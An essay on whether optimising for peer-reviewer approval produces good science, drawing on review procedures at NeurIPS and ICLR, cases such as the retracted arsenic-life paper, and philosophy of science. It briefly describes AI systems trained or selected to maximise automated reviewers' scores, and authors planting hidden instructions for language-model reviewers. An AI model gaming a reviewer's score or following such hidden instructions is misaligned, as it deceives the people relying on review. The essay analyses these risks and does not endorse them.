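# Whether optimising for reviewer approval can yield genuinely good scientific results

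## What reviewers approve and what makes a result good

In peer review, experts in a field judge a piece of research before a journal publishes it or a conference accepts it. Scientists depend on publications for jobs and grants, so they have reason to write papers that reviewers will like. AI systems now carry out research too, and their developers can grade them by the scores that human or automated reviewers give their papers. Reviewer approval means a favourable score or an acceptance from either kind of reviewer. People disagree about whether pursuing approval leads to good science, because reviewers judge an account of the research and can be wrong about whether the account is true and whether it matters.

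### How peer review works

At a journal, authors send a manuscript to an editor, who may turn it down without review, known as desk rejection. Otherwise, the editor asks a few outside experts for written reports and uses them as advice in making the decision. Under *Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process*, from the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, a journal does not have to follow its reviewers' advice, whether they favour or oppose publication, and an editor may weigh things unrelated to a paper's quality, such as whether it suits the journal. Some editors want an independent biostatistician to analyse a clinical trial's data before they accept the paper, while others only ask the authors to state whether outsiders can have the data. The committee acknowledges that people widely debate the value of peer review. It lists modest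 practical benefits, namely that review helps editors choose papers and often improves the quality of reporting.

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at annual conferences, which judge thousands of papers at once. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR 2026) received 19,525 valid submissions and accepted 5,355 (27.4%). Its 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews.

NeurIPS, another of the field's large conferences, describes its review procedure in its main-track handbook (2026). Authors submit an anonymous paper with at most nine pages of main text, and may attach appendices, code and data. Each reviewer writes an assessment, rates quality, clarity, significance and originality from 1 to 4, and gives an overall score from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). The authors reply, and the reviewers discuss the paper with an area chair, a researcher who oversees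 a batch of submissions. The area chair then recommends a decision and settles it with a more senior colleague. NeurIPS tells area chairs to look at the comments more than the scores, but a chair who wants to overrule a unanimous panel has to write a justification as thorough as a full review. NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) states that the area chairs' judgement "largely determines our program".

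Reviewers work from the paper. At NeurIPS they need not read the supplementary material, and they may run the submitted code, though the handbook's advice on running it is about security, since nobody has vetted the code. Their job does not include repeating the experiments. Under the NeurIPS (2026) reviewing guidelines, reviewers of theoretical papers should examine the core arguments closely enough to be confident in them, but need not verify every line of a proof. Each reviewer rates their confidence from 1 to 5. Only a 5 means the reviewer checked the mathematics and other details carefully, and a 3 or lower means the reviewer did not. A reviewer can recommend acceptance at any confidence level.

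A direct check, by contrast, tests the claim itself by replicating the finding with new evidence, running the code or checking the proof. ICLR carried out a very limited check of this kind in 2026, after many submissions turned out to cite documents that do not exist, a common fault in text from AI language models. A program compared each paper's references with bibliographic databases, at least three people looked at every flagged paper, and the conference rejected those confirmed to contain invented references. This process tested only whether the cited documents existed, which is much easier to find out than whether an experiment would replicate.

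### Correctness and significance

A result is correct if its claims are true, or if the evidence supports them as strongly as the authors say. The second condition is included because often nobody yet knows whether a claim is true, and a cautious paper can still report weak evidence accurately. Significance is how much a correct result adds to understanding, later research or practice. A false claim about an important subject therefore has no significance in this sense, although a reviewer who believes it may think it very significant.

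Review forms make a similar distinction. Under quality, NeurIPS asks whether a submission is technically sound and its claims are well supported. Under significance, it asks whether other people are likely to use the ideas or build on them. eLife, a life-sciences journal, no longer accepts or rejects papers after review. Instead, it publishes separate ratings for significance, from "useful" to "landmark", and strength of evidence, from "inadequate" to "exceptional". One of the journal's made-up examples is an inventory of genes whose activity changes as the human heart ages, which is rated useful and has solid evidence. Another is the discovery of a new way for mammalian cells to move, which would be fundamental if confirmed but rests partly on inadequate analyses.

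Most venues have to combine their judgements of soundness and novelty into one decision, so the decision doesn't show which judgement determined the outcome. For the overall score at NeurIPS, the handbook's example of a 2 is a paper with technical flaws and weak evaluation, and its examples of a 1 include a paper with well-known results. A sound paper can therefore score below a flawed one if its results are already well known.

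### Approval and quality in four kinds of case

Reviewers approved *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, by Diederik Kingma and Max Welling, and the paper proved good. It introduced the variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns a compact description of its data and can generate new examples from it. ICLR (2024) gave the paper the conference's first Test of Time award, after looking for papers from 2013 and 2014 with lasting impact. A decade of influence on other researchers is better evidence of quality than the original reviews. But the organisers considered only papers the conference had accepted, so the award doesn't show how many good papers reviewers rejected.

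All three reviewers loved the "arsenic life" paper, but its result proved bad. In December 2010 *Science* published the paper, by Felisa Wolfe-Simon and eleven co-authors, on a bacterium that could apparently build arsenic into its DNA in place of phosphorus, an element that all known life needs. The Sandwalk blog post *Reviewing the "Arseniclife" Paper* (2013) reproduces the openings of the reviews, which USA Today had obtained through a freedom-of-information request. One reviewer called the task "a rare pleasure" and praised the "solid data supporting the conclusion".

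Other scientists objected at once, and many suspected that traces of phosphate contaminating the materials had kept the bacteria alive. In 2012 two groups tried to reproduce the finding and failed. *Science* retracted the paper in July 2025 on the grounds that the experiments did not support the key conclusions. Retraction Watch's *After 15 years of controversy, Science retracts ‘arsenic life’ paper* (2025) reports that the authors still disagree, saying that they answered the contamination argument in 2011 and that the replications departed from their conditions. Their case is weak, given two failed replications and a claim that conflicts with basic chemistry. Sanders, a biologist who had long called for the retraction, points out in *The ‘arsenic life’ paper’s retraction is good* (2025) that a supplementary table in the paper already contained signs of the phosphate problem. Sanders also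 thinks that the journal found such an important claim irresistible.

A more recent retraction is less clear-cut, because a revised version of the paper may hold up even though the one that reviewers approved did not. In April 2024 *Nature* published an estimate of the economic damage from climate change. Other papers had cited it 168 times by the time its authors withdrew it, according to Retraction Watch. Two published critiques had questioned the data and methods. Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025) explains that the authors revised their analysis, *Nature* judged the changes too large for a correction, and the authors now plan to submit a new version.

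Reviewers and editors also turn away good work. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed that chemically modified building blocks let synthetic messenger RNA, which carries a cell's instructions for making proteins, escape an unwanted immune reaction. The scientific background to the Nobel Prize (2023) in Physiology or Medicine describes their discovery as critical to the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19. Accounts of the paper's rejections differ. Bansal (2023) reports that *Nature* and *Science* both rejected it and that reviewers found it "not novel". In Times Higher Education's *Vaccine pioneers overcame rejection and demotion to win Nobel*, academics recall a desk rejection at *Nature*, which would have been an editor's decision. *Tributaries of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine* reports that three journals turned the paper down, one of which considered it "an incremental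 advancement". The objections quoted in these accounts are all about significance, and nobody in them questions whether the result was correct. *Immunity* then accepted the paper in 2005, so approval depended on the journal as well as on the work.

Papers that reviewers were right to reject are harder to identify, since rejected work often stays private and few people go back to check it. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment at the 2021 NeurIPS conference that found four. The organisers sent a tenth of the submissions to two committees that did not know of each other, and normally accepted a paper if either committee did. In four cases, the conference rejected a paper that one committee had accepted, because of what the organisers considered a fatal flaw. In an ordinary year, each of these papers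 would have gone to only one committee and might have been published. In two further cases, the committees could not agree on whether a flaw was fatal, and the conference accepted both papers on conditions. *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment*, also by Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, reports that the problems one committee caught and the other missed across the whole experiment included incorrect proofs and faulty methods.

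### Selecting for approval and generating for approval

Selection for approval means choosing the existing work that reviewers score highest, while generation for approval means shaping the research or its write-up so that reviewers will score it highly. When an editor selects from finished manuscripts, the result depends on how well reviewers' opinions track quality among those manuscripts. When authors write with reviewers in mind, the manuscripts themselves change. Careful prose or a long list of experiments may once have been a sign of good work, but an author can supply either without doing good work.

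Writing for approval can be benign, since authors who revise to satisfy reviewers may well run a missing analysis or drop a claim they cannot support. eLife compared its ratings of the evidence in 2,051 papers before and after revision. Few were first rated inadequate, but 22 of those (53.7%) rose to solid or better. This is encouraging, but the ratings after revision are also a form of approval, so they are not independent evidence that the claims became truer.

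Other ways of pleasing reviewers do not change the research. NeurIPS prohibits "thin slicing", in which authors submit several very similar papers in the hope that one is accepted. It also warns reviewers who use its approved language model that some authors may have tuned their text to get a favourable response from such a model. Hidden instructions to the model break the rules, but the organisers call this tuning a gray zone.

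A career system can optimise for reviewer approval by promoting people who publish widely and in prestigious journals. ICMJE complains that institutions misuse the journal impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's articles, to judge individual researchers for hiring, promotion and funding. Under such a system, habits that win approval can spread even among scientists who never set out to please a reviewer. The system can also push out people whose work has not yet won approval. In 1995, for example, the University of Pennsylvania demoted Karikó because her superiors thought her work on mRNA unproductive, according to Times Higher Education.

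An AI system can also optimise for reviewers' scores. Its developers can have it write many papers and keep the best-scoring ones (selection), or train it so that high-scoring papers become more likely (generation). They may also replace human reviewers with an automated reviewer, an AI system that reads a paper and returns a score, criticisms or a decision. Optimisation pressure is how hard someone pursues a score, for instance how many candidates they compare or how long they train a model on it. Automated review can greatly increase this pressure, because a program reviewed by another program can make far more attempts than a human author, who can try only a handful of drafts and journals.

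### Three claims to test

The statement that seeking approval leads to good science could mean any of the following:

- The possibility claim: seeking approval sometimes yields good results.
- The average claim: seeking approval raises the quality of results on average.
- The reliability claim: seeking approval yields good results dependably, even under strong optimisation pressure.

The claim that optimising for reviewer approval can yield good scientific results is hard to refute. Opponents would have to show that work shaped or chosen for approval is never both correct and significant, and one clear counterexample would defeat them. A good paper that passed review is not enough of a counterexample, because the researchers might have done the same work with no reviewers to please.

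Testing the average claim requires a comparison. For selection, the natural test is to compare approved papers with rejected ones, or with papers drawn at random. The claim would fail if the approved papers replicated no more often and mattered no more to later research. For generation, the test is to compare the work of similar researchers with and without the pressure to please reviewers. A lower share of correct results under heavier pressure would count against the claim. One scandal like the arsenic paper is weak evidence against it, because results can be good on average despite some bad failures. The claim could also hold for correctness but not for significance, or the other way round.

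According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become less reliable once people optimise for it. Review scores are vulnerable to this because they are a proxy for scientific quality, which is hard to measure.

Goodhart's law threatens the reliability claim more directly than the others. The claim would fail if quality stopped rising, or fell, while scores kept climbing, or if the top-scoring papers in a very large pool contained more errors than papers scoring slightly lower. Evidence from ordinary authors at ordinary journals cannot establish the claim, because few of them optimise for the score as hard as a long training run would. Even if the claim failed under that much optimisation, seeking approval might still do some good under the weaker pressure most scientists face.

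## Does expert approval define good science or only indicate it?

Goodhart's law applies to review scores only if they are a proxy for something else. If expert approval were what makes research good, as a parliament's vote makes a bill a law, then raising approval would raise quality by definition. The alternative is that research is good or bad whatever experts think of it, and their approval is only evidence of its quality.

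### Truth as the final opinion

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce came close to defining truth as agreement. In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), he proposed that our idea of a thing is only our idea of its practical effects. To call a diamond hard, for example, is to say that most other substances will not scratch it. He then applied this rule to reality. Real things affect us by causing beliefs, so he had to explain what separates true beliefs from false ones. He answered that the true opinion is the one "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate". His example was the speed of light, which researchers measured from the eclipses of Jupiter's moons, from the apparent shift of the stars and by several other methods. Their results might differ at first, but would converge as each of them improved their method.

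Peirce considered the objection that this makes reality depend on opinion, and replied that reality does not depend on what "any finite number of men" think. Even if everyone believed a falsehood for as long as the human race lasted, it would still be false, because investigation carried far enough, perhaps by another species, would lead to a different belief. He admitted that scientists' confidence that investigation will converge on the truth is a hope.

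*The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (Longino, 2002), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives two readings of Peirce. Either truth depends on investigators' eventual agreement, or reality causes that agreement. Agreement constitutes truth only on the first reading. Atkins (2018), in *Peirce on Truth as the Predestinate Opinion*, notes that Peirce later described truth as what people would believe if they could figure out the right method of inquiry. None of these versions lets a review panel's approval make a claim true, because a panel is a few people who stop investigating when they submit their reports.

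### Objectivity as surviving criticism

Longino's own theory is closer to how scientific institutions work. In *How Values Can Be Good for Science*, Longino argues that data support a hypothesis only in combination with background assumptions. Suppose that a hormone's level rises and falls with some behaviour. This is evidence that the hormone causes the behaviour if hormones generally regulate the processes in which they occur, but not if they are by-products of them. Researchers tend to take such assumptions for granted, so they need others to point them out. In Longino's view, justifying a claim therefore includes exposing the data, reasoning and assumptions behind it to criticism from a variety of perspectives.

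That criticism is effective only if the community meets four conditions:

- Venues: there are recognised places for criticising research.
- Uptake: people's beliefs change over time in response to the criticism.
- Public standards: critics appeal to standards that everyone can see, and can criticise the standards too.
- Tempered equality of intellectual authority: any perspective may have something to contribute, but people can lose their equal standing if they do not engage with criticism.

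Under this theory, approval is part of what justifies a claim, but it doesn't make the claim true. Approval still bears on correctness, because how strongly the evidence supports a claim depends on background assumptions, and Longino thinks critical discussion is the only check on the most basic of these.

Ordinary peer review provides a venue for criticism, and Longino mentions it as an example of the critical practices built into scientific institutions. But reviewers can criticise only what they can see. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a call for journal editors to do much more to make authors release their raw data, so that reviewers can do their job properly.

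Review meets Longino's uptake condition less well. Authors often revise a paper to satisfy its reviewers, but if it is rejected, they can send it unchanged to another journal. The condition also concerns what the whole community believes, and the encyclopedia cites findings that scientists seldom try to replicate results and that contradicted results persist in the literature.

Journals and conferences publish their criteria, but how a reviewer applies them is harder to see. *A Kuhnian Critique of Psychometric Research on Peer Review* (Lee, 2012) describes an analysis of more than 400 reviews of 153 manuscripts submitted to American Psychological Association journals. Two reviewers of the same manuscript rarely made the same critical points. They also seldom contradicted each other, because they wrote about different aspects of the paper.

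Tempered equality is the condition that peer review is furthest from meeting. Reviewers have power over authors, and the encyclopedia lists documented biases related to gender, language, nationality and prestige. Hiding authors' names, as NeurIPS does, is a partial remedy. Reviewers also have unequal influence among themselves. Smith, Kennard and colleagues (2025), in *How Values and Uncertainty Shape Scientific Advance in Peer Review*, analysed 80,000 reviews of 28,000 manuscripts in engineering and the life sciences, and found that when reviewers disagreed, editors sided with the most negative one, though this may be sensible caution.

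Even a community that met all four conditions could approve a false claim. Longino points out that an assumption shared by everyone escapes criticism, and may even be reinforced because it appears to have survived it. She distinguishes between narrow justification, which requires a claim to survive criticism from every perspective within a community, and broad justification, which also requires it to survive criticism from outside. A claim that is narrowly justified today may not be acceptable to the same community later. Acceptance by two or three reviewers falls well short even of narrow justification.

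### A miscount that lasted for decades

The opposing view is that truth does not depend on expert approval, which is at best good evidence of it. In *Unacceptable Images* and later chapters of *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), Philip Kitcher defends the everyday idea that inquiry finds truths about independent objects. The history of the human chromosome count supports this idea, because experts agreed on the wrong number for more than thirty years.

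According to *History and evolution of cytogenetics*, the zoologist Theophilus Painter concluded in the early 1920s that human cells have 48 chromosomes, although he noted in 1923 that his best cells showed only 46. At least 40 studies confirmed the figure of 48 over the next 33 years. *A History of the Discovery of Random X Chromosome Inactivation* gives the counts from one of them, which Tao-Chiuh Hsu published in the *Journal of Heredity* in 1952. Hsu reported 48 chromosomes in 91 of 124 spleen cells and in all four of the skin cells he examined, and 46 in only 11 spleen cells.

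Tjio and Levan (1956), in *The Chromosome Number of Man*, corrected the number with a better technique. They grew lung cells from four human embryos and used the drug colchicine to accumulate more cells at the stage of division when chromosomes are easiest to count. They also treated the cells with a dilute solution to spread the chromosomes apart, but only for a minute or two, because longer treatment blurred the outlines. Excluding cells that looked damaged, they counted 265 and found 46 chromosomes in all but four. They did not want to announce a new number for the whole species until someone had checked the cells that produce sperm.

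Their paper also shows how the expected answer had influenced other scientists. A team studying liver cells from human embryos repeatedly counted 46 chromosomes, and suspended the project because it could not find all 48. Levan had earlier found a cell with 48 chromosomes in a culture where the numbers varied, and had naturally assumed 48 was normal. When Tjio and Levan re-examined other researchers' published photographs, including one of Hsu's, they thought many fitted 46 better than 48.

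The number of chromosomes in human cells did not change in 1956, so expert approval had not made 48 correct. Peirce could fairly answer that the earlier consensus was not the final opinion, but this concedes that what experts agreed on in 1950 could be false. The case also weakens approval as evidence. Forty confirmations would have been very strong evidence if the researchers had counted independently, but they all knew what number to expect. An author in 1950 who only wanted reviewers to accept a chromosome count would have done better to report 48.

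Scientists can also agree too early when they share results freely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a mathematical model by the philosopher Kevin Zollman in which researchers choose between hypotheses and share what they find. The group was most likely to settle on the correct hypothesis when each researcher heard from only two neighbours, though it took longer to agree. When everyone heard from everyone, the group sometimes settled permanently on the wrong hypothesis. Zollman suggests that something similar led doctors to give up too soon on the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. Later work, however, found that the risk almost vanishes with more researchers or a bigger gap between the hypotheses' chances of success, so the model shows that early agreement can be harmful, but not that it usually is.

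### From ideal critics to actual reviewers

The argument that approval cannot come apart from quality can be written as two premises and two conclusions:

1. Good science is whatever competent critics would accept.
2. The reviewers at journals and conferences are competent critics.
3. So good science is whatever those reviewers accept.
4. So optimising for acceptance is optimising for good science.

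The premises sound reasonable only if "competent critics" means something different in each. Defining good science by the judgement of critics is plausible if they are like Peirce's investigators, who carry on for as long as it takes, or like a community that meets Longino's conditions. A journal's reviewers are two or three busy people who read the authors' account of the work once or twice. They may be competent in the ordinary sense without their acceptance being what makes a paper good.

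The small number of reviewers matters because experts often disagree. Lee collects figures for single-rater reliability, which measures how closely two reviewers' ratings of the same submission match. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the ratings are no more alike than ratings of different submissions. For grant proposals to the US National Science Foundation, reliability was 0.25 in chemical dynamics, 0.32 in solid-state physics and 0.37 in economics, compared with about 0.6 for essay marking. In an Australian study, averaging about four reviewers per proposal raised reliability only to about 0.47. Lee points out that some of this disagreement is healthy, since an editor may deliberately choose one reviewer for their knowledge of statistics and another for their knowledge of the subject. The result for any one paper still depends a good deal on who reviews it.

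It also matters when experts judge a paper. The three reviewers of the arsenic paper were satisfied in 2010, but other scientists objected once it was published, and the failed replications followed in 2012. Longer and wider scrutiny exposed the problem, as Peirce and Longino would expect, but by then an author who wanted only to get the paper into *Science* would already have succeeded.

The step from the third line to the fourth raises another problem, because authors who optimise for acceptance can influence what reviewers see. This wouldn't matter if acceptance were the same as quality, since whatever increased one would increase the other. But if acceptance only indicates quality, authors can gain it without improving the research, just as holding a thermometer against a hot lamp raises the reading without giving anyone a fever. For instance, they can leave out a failed experiment, an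 omission that an ideal critic with unlimited time might discover but a real reviewer would not.

The argument fails even if "competent critics" keeps one meaning throughout. If they are ideal critics, good science may well be what they would accept, but nobody can submit a paper to them. If they are actual reviewers, authors can aim at their acceptance, but the first premise is false, as the arsenic paper shows. A more modest defence is that actual reviewers are the best available guide to what ideal critics would say. This may be true, but anyone who offers this defence has given up the claim that approval defines quality. Evidence must then settle how reliable a guide reviewers are, and whether they remain reliable when authors aim to please them.

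### Significance and human interests

Approval has a better claim to define significance, because how much a result matters depends partly on what people want to know or do. Kitcher argues that science aims at significant truths, since most truths are not worth finding. *Genuine Problems and the Significance of Science* (Brown, 2010) explains this using Kitcher's comparison with maps. A subway map distorts distances and leaves out most streets, which makes it useful to passengers but not to hikers. Kitcher thinks that no atlas could serve every purpose, and likewise that no list of important truths holds for everyone regardless of their interests.

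Kitcher describes significance as a network, which he calls a significance graph. It links a field's questions, findings and techniques to practical goals and to broad questions people are naturally curious about, such as what our early human ancestors were like. A narrow technical result is significant if it helps with something else in the network that is already significant. The cloning of Dolly the sheep, for example, mattered partly for what it could reveal about animal development and partly for its promise in farming and medicine. On this account, the truth of a result still doesn't depend on anybody's interests.

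Brown objects that natural curiosity is too weak a foundation for significance. Kitcher challenges other accounts of the aims of science by asking what would be so valuable about achieving them, and Brown thinks Kitcher has little to say when his own account faces the same question. Brown prefers to base significance on whether research addresses a genuine problem arising from a concrete situation, an idea he takes from the philosopher John Dewey. If Brown is right, reviewers' interest is not enough to make a result significant, because they could be interested in a problem that isn't genuine.

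### Shared values, different weights

Even people with the same values can disagree about which work is better. Kuhn, in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, lists five qualities that scientists look for in a theory: accuracy, consistency, broad scope, simplicity and fruitfulness in leading to new findings. Scientists still have to decide how to apply each quality and which matters most. When Copernicus proposed that the Earth moves around the Sun, his system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's older one, in which the Earth stands still. Ptolemy's system was more consistent with the physics of the time. Copernicus's was simpler in one way, because it needed one circle per planet instead of two to explain the general pattern of the planets' motions, but calculating the planets' positions took no less work. A competent astronomer could reasonably have preferred either system.

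Since no rule can settle the choice between rival theories, Kuhn recommended trusting the judgement of trained scientists, and asked what better criterion there could be than "the decision of the scientific group". Critics accused him of reducing science to mob psychology, which he called a total misunderstanding. The group he meant was a whole community of specialists deciding over many years whether to replace a theory, so his recommendation does not automatically extend to a few reviewers judging one paper.

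Lee applies Kuhn's point to peer review. Two reviewers may both value novelty and still disagree about whether a paper is novel, because one is thinking of its method and the other of its findings. Smith and colleagues found a similar pattern in their large set of reviews. Engineers and life scientists relied on the same criteria, chiefly novelty and accuracy, but individual reviewers weighed them differently. Lee thinks such disagreement may well be reasonable when a field is divided between rival theories, but considers it an open question in ordinary periods.

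If reviewers had a special ability to recognise significance, one might expect them to agree about it more than they agree about methods. The reliability figures that Lee collects show no consistent difference:

| Reviewers' ratings for | Importance or originality | Methods or design |
|---|---|---|
| Australian Research Council grants | 0.17 (originality) | 0.15 (methodology) |
| *Educational Psychology* | 0.12 (significance) | 0.23 (research design) |
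| *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* | 0.28 (importance of contribution) | 0.19 (design and analysis) |

We cannot tell from these numbers who is right, and Kuhn would predict low agreement about significance even among good judges. But such low agreement makes it hard to treat one reviewer's opinion as the judgement of the field.

### How far reviewers' authority extends

Reviewers have more authority over a result's significance than over its correctness, but only over part of its significance. They are members of the field, and often the people who would use the result. If specialists say they have wanted to know something for years, that is evidence that the answer would interest them, and their interest is also part of what makes it significant. By contrast, chromosome researchers' belief that humans have 48 chromosomes did nothing to make it true.

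Significance also depends on people outside the field. In what Kitcher calls well-ordered science, research priorities match what a representative group of citizens would choose after deliberating with experts, who would advise them on feasibility and cost. A review of his later book, *Science in a Democratic Society*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews summarises his view as deferring to scientists where appropriate while holding that nobody is an expert on value judgements. If so, three specialists can judge what interests their field, but they have no special standing to decide how much a result matters to patients or taxpayers.

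A result's significance can also depend partly on the research or treatments that it later leads to. Reviewers have to predict these and can be wrong, as the journals that turned down Karikó and Weissman's work on messenger RNA were.

When researchers try to please reviewers, whether the reviewers remain authoritative about significance depends on what the researchers change. If they find out what their colleagues want to know and then investigate it, their work may become more significant. But describing an ordinary result as the answer to a famous question makes the work no more significant. Reviewers may be right that an answer would be important, but they have no special authority on whether the paper contains one, because that is a matter of correctness.

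A preference for exciting results can make published research less reliable. Lee (2015) reports that reviewers and editors tend to prefer new and statistically significant effects, meaning results that would be unlikely if only chance were involved. Wanting to learn about new effects is reasonable, but authors chasing statistical significance have increasingly turned to questionable research practices, which has led to more published false positives.

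## The argument that trying to convince others leads to truth

An author who wants to convince sceptical reviewers has reason to do things that also improve research, such as running a control experiment before anyone asks for it. Philosophers, psychologists and economists have each developed part of the argument that seeking approval leads to correct results. Scientists who want credit have to convince their colleagues. People judge other people's arguments better than their own, and checking a result is often easier than finding it. True claims should therefore be easier to defend than false ones, which would make being right the easiest way to win approval. Economists add that even an author who would rather hide bad results may end up revealing them.

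### Working for credit

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) asks whether scientists with selfish motives might serve science better than scientists who care only about truth. He imagines a community of chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, or they can guess and build models. Everyone agrees that crystallography is more likely to work, so if each chemist chooses the better method, they all choose crystallography. This wastes effort, because beyond a certain point another crystallographer adds little to the chance of success. Some chemists should be building models in case crystallography fails.

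A prize for finding the structure can produce this division of labour. Kitcher assumes that if a method succeeds, everyone using it has an equal chance of winning, so a chemist using a popular method may do better by switching to a less promising one with fewer competitors. In one version of his model, a method with n workers succeeds with probability p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is its chance of success with unlimited workers and k determines how quickly adding workers raises the probability towards p. He also assumes, for simplicity, that at most one method can work.

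Suppose there are 20 chemists, p is 0.5 for crystallography and 0.4 for model-building, and k is 0.2. If all 20 use crystallography, they have a 49% chance of finding the structure. The best split is 11 crystallographers and 9 model-builders, which raises the chance to 78%. Chemists who care only about the prize would settle at 12 and 8, where nobody gains by switching, and their chance would be 77%.

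Competition works less well if a method needs many workers before it has any prospect of success. A chemist who switches to it alone then gains nothing, and the whole community can get stuck on a single method. Kitcher suggests that powerful laboratory directors can help because they can move a whole team at once.

Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, argues that the priority rule spreads effort across research programmes in a way that benefits society. Under this rule, the first scientist to make a discovery gets the credit, and others working towards it get none, however close they were.

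These arguments are about how scientists choose what to work on, and rest on the assumption that the community can recognise a right answer. Kitcher assumes that any answer to the chemists' problem is "recognizably either correct or incorrect". When he extends the model to rival theories, he assumes that a theory that overcomes all its known difficulties is true, although he concedes in a footnote that ingenuity can keep a false theory looking plausible. Under these assumptions nobody can win the prize with a wrong answer, but the arsenic paper got into *Science* with one. The desire for credit therefore leads to truth only if the people who award credit can tell good work from bad.

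### Judging other people's arguments

Trying to convince others may lead to truth. Mercier and Sperber, in *Why do humans reason?*, propose that human reasoning serves to produce and evaluate arguments, rather than mainly to improve each person's own beliefs. This would explain why people tend to look for reasons that support what they already think. This bias does less harm in a debate than in private thought, because people who disagree will examine the reasons more critically than the person who offered them.

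Experiments on group reasoning support this view. In the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle, participants usually see four cards showing E, K, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, because an odd number behind the E or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Many people choose E and 4 instead.

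In *Collaborative Reasoning* (1998), David Moshman and Molly Geil gave the task to 143 undergraduates, of whom 32 worked alone and the rest worked in 20 groups of five or six. Only 9% of the individuals chose the right cards, compared with 75% of the groups. At that individual success rate, only about 40% of groups would include a student who could have solved the task alone, so the groups must have done more than defer to their best member.

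Mercier and Sperber (2019) add that people consistently underestimate how well exchanging arguments works. They apply this to science too and hope that critical discussion among scientists will eventually favour their own theory.

However, the selection task is much easier for groups than peer review. It has a definite answer that most people accept once someone explains it, every student could see all four cards, and nobody stood to gain from persuading the others of a wrong answer. Reviewers see only the evidence an author includes, and the author wants the paper accepted. Critical discussion also depends on somebody disagreeing, and for decades hardly anyone disputed the count of 48 chromosomes.

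### Checking and finding

Reviewers have an advantage if checking an answer is easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to give 8,051 takes some work, but a single multiplication confirms that 83 and 97 are correct. Parts of science are similar. Biologists took decades to develop a technique good enough to count human chromosomes correctly, but once Tjio and Levan described theirs, another laboratory could repeat the count much more quickly. The clearest case is a mathematical proof written in a formal language, because a computer can check every step.

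But many scientific claims are about as hard to check as they were to find. To check that a drug prevents heart attacks over five years, somebody has to give it to patients and wait five years. Reading the paper's account of the trial is much easier, but it does not directly check the claim.

Checking something can even be harder than producing it. An author with a language model can invent a reference in seconds, but ICLR had several people look at each suspect paper. If authors can produce plausible errors faster than reviewers can find them, reviewers lose their advantage.

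### The cost of defending a false claim

If reviewers can check claims with reasonable effort, false claims should be hard to defend. An author whose claim is true can run whatever extra test a reviewer asks for and expect it to support the claim, while an author whose claim is false has to get lucky, find an excuse or invent data that are consistent with everything else in the paper.

For example, suppose reviewers ask for three more tests, and a true claim passes each test 95% of the time and a false claim 20% of the time. A true claim then passes all three tests 86% of the time, and a false claim less than 1% of the time. An author who had to start again after every failure would need 125 attempts on average to get a false claim through.

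The difference is much smaller if the author can quietly repeat only the test that failed. A false claim then needs an average of five attempts per test, or 15 in total, while a true claim needs about three. That is still more work for the false claim, but 15 attempts would not deter an author who badly wants the paper accepted. Those attempts might take years if each test is a field study, but only minutes if each is a new analysis of existing data.

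How hard a claim is to defend also depends on what reviewers already believe. At least in the short run, a false claim that fits those beliefs, such as the claim in 1950 that humans have 48 chromosomes, can be easier to defend than a true one.

### When hiding evidence gains nothing

Economists have studied a related problem in which one person wants to persuade another and has verifiable evidence, which they can withhold but not forge. Under certain conditions, publishing the good results and hiding the bad ones does not work for an author in this position.

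Suppose an author has tested a treatment in four trials, and each number of successes from zero to four is equally likely. Reviewers know that the author ran four trials, and they rate the treatment by how many successes they think it had. The author can either publish the full record or say nothing.

- If every author stayed silent, reviewers would assume two successes, which is the average. Authors with three or four successes would therefore publish.
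- Reviewers would then realise that a silent author had at most two successes, with an average of one. Authors with two successes would therefore publish as well.
- The silent authors would now have zero or one success, with an average of a half, so those with one success would publish too.

Only authors with no successes end up with nothing to gain by publishing, so reviewers can infer that an author who publishes nothing had no successes. Economists call this process unravelling. It also applies to an author who publishes only some of the trials. If reviewers know there were four trials and see three successes, they will assume the fourth failed.

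Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that a single party who wants a particular decision may reveal everything relevant if the decision-maker thinks strategically, knows which variables matter and knows what that party wants. This is the best support for the argument so far, because it does not require the author to care about the truth. The reviewer needs a good idea of what the author ought to be able to show, but no independent evidence.

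### When readers do not know what the author tried

Some authors have reason to withhold their results when reviewers lack that knowledge. Suppose that half of all authors never managed to run their four trials, and reviewers cannot tell which authors. A silent author might then have no results to report. Reviewers would expect about 1.6 successes from a silent author, so authors with zero or one success would do better to stay silent.

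*Disclosure models* (Jiang, 2025), a set of lecture slides on financial reporting, describes this as giving managers the benefit of the doubt. Managers whose news is bad enough can withhold it, even though investors are suspicious of their silence. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* (Hummel, Morgan and Stocken) points out that this kind of doubt is common, because people who evaluate testimony are often unsure how much the witness knows.

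Reviewers may know even less about how many analyses an author tried. Suppose a researcher tests for 20 effects, none of which exists, and calls a result significant if it passes the usual 5% threshold. Each test has a 5% chance of a false positive. If the tests are independent, the chance that all 20 correctly find nothing is 0.95^20, or about 36%. The researcher therefore has about a 64% chance of getting at least one false positive, and can write a paper about it without forging anything. Dziuda's *Strategic Argumentation* uses academic authors as an example of this behaviour, since they will not fabricate results but can present them selectively.

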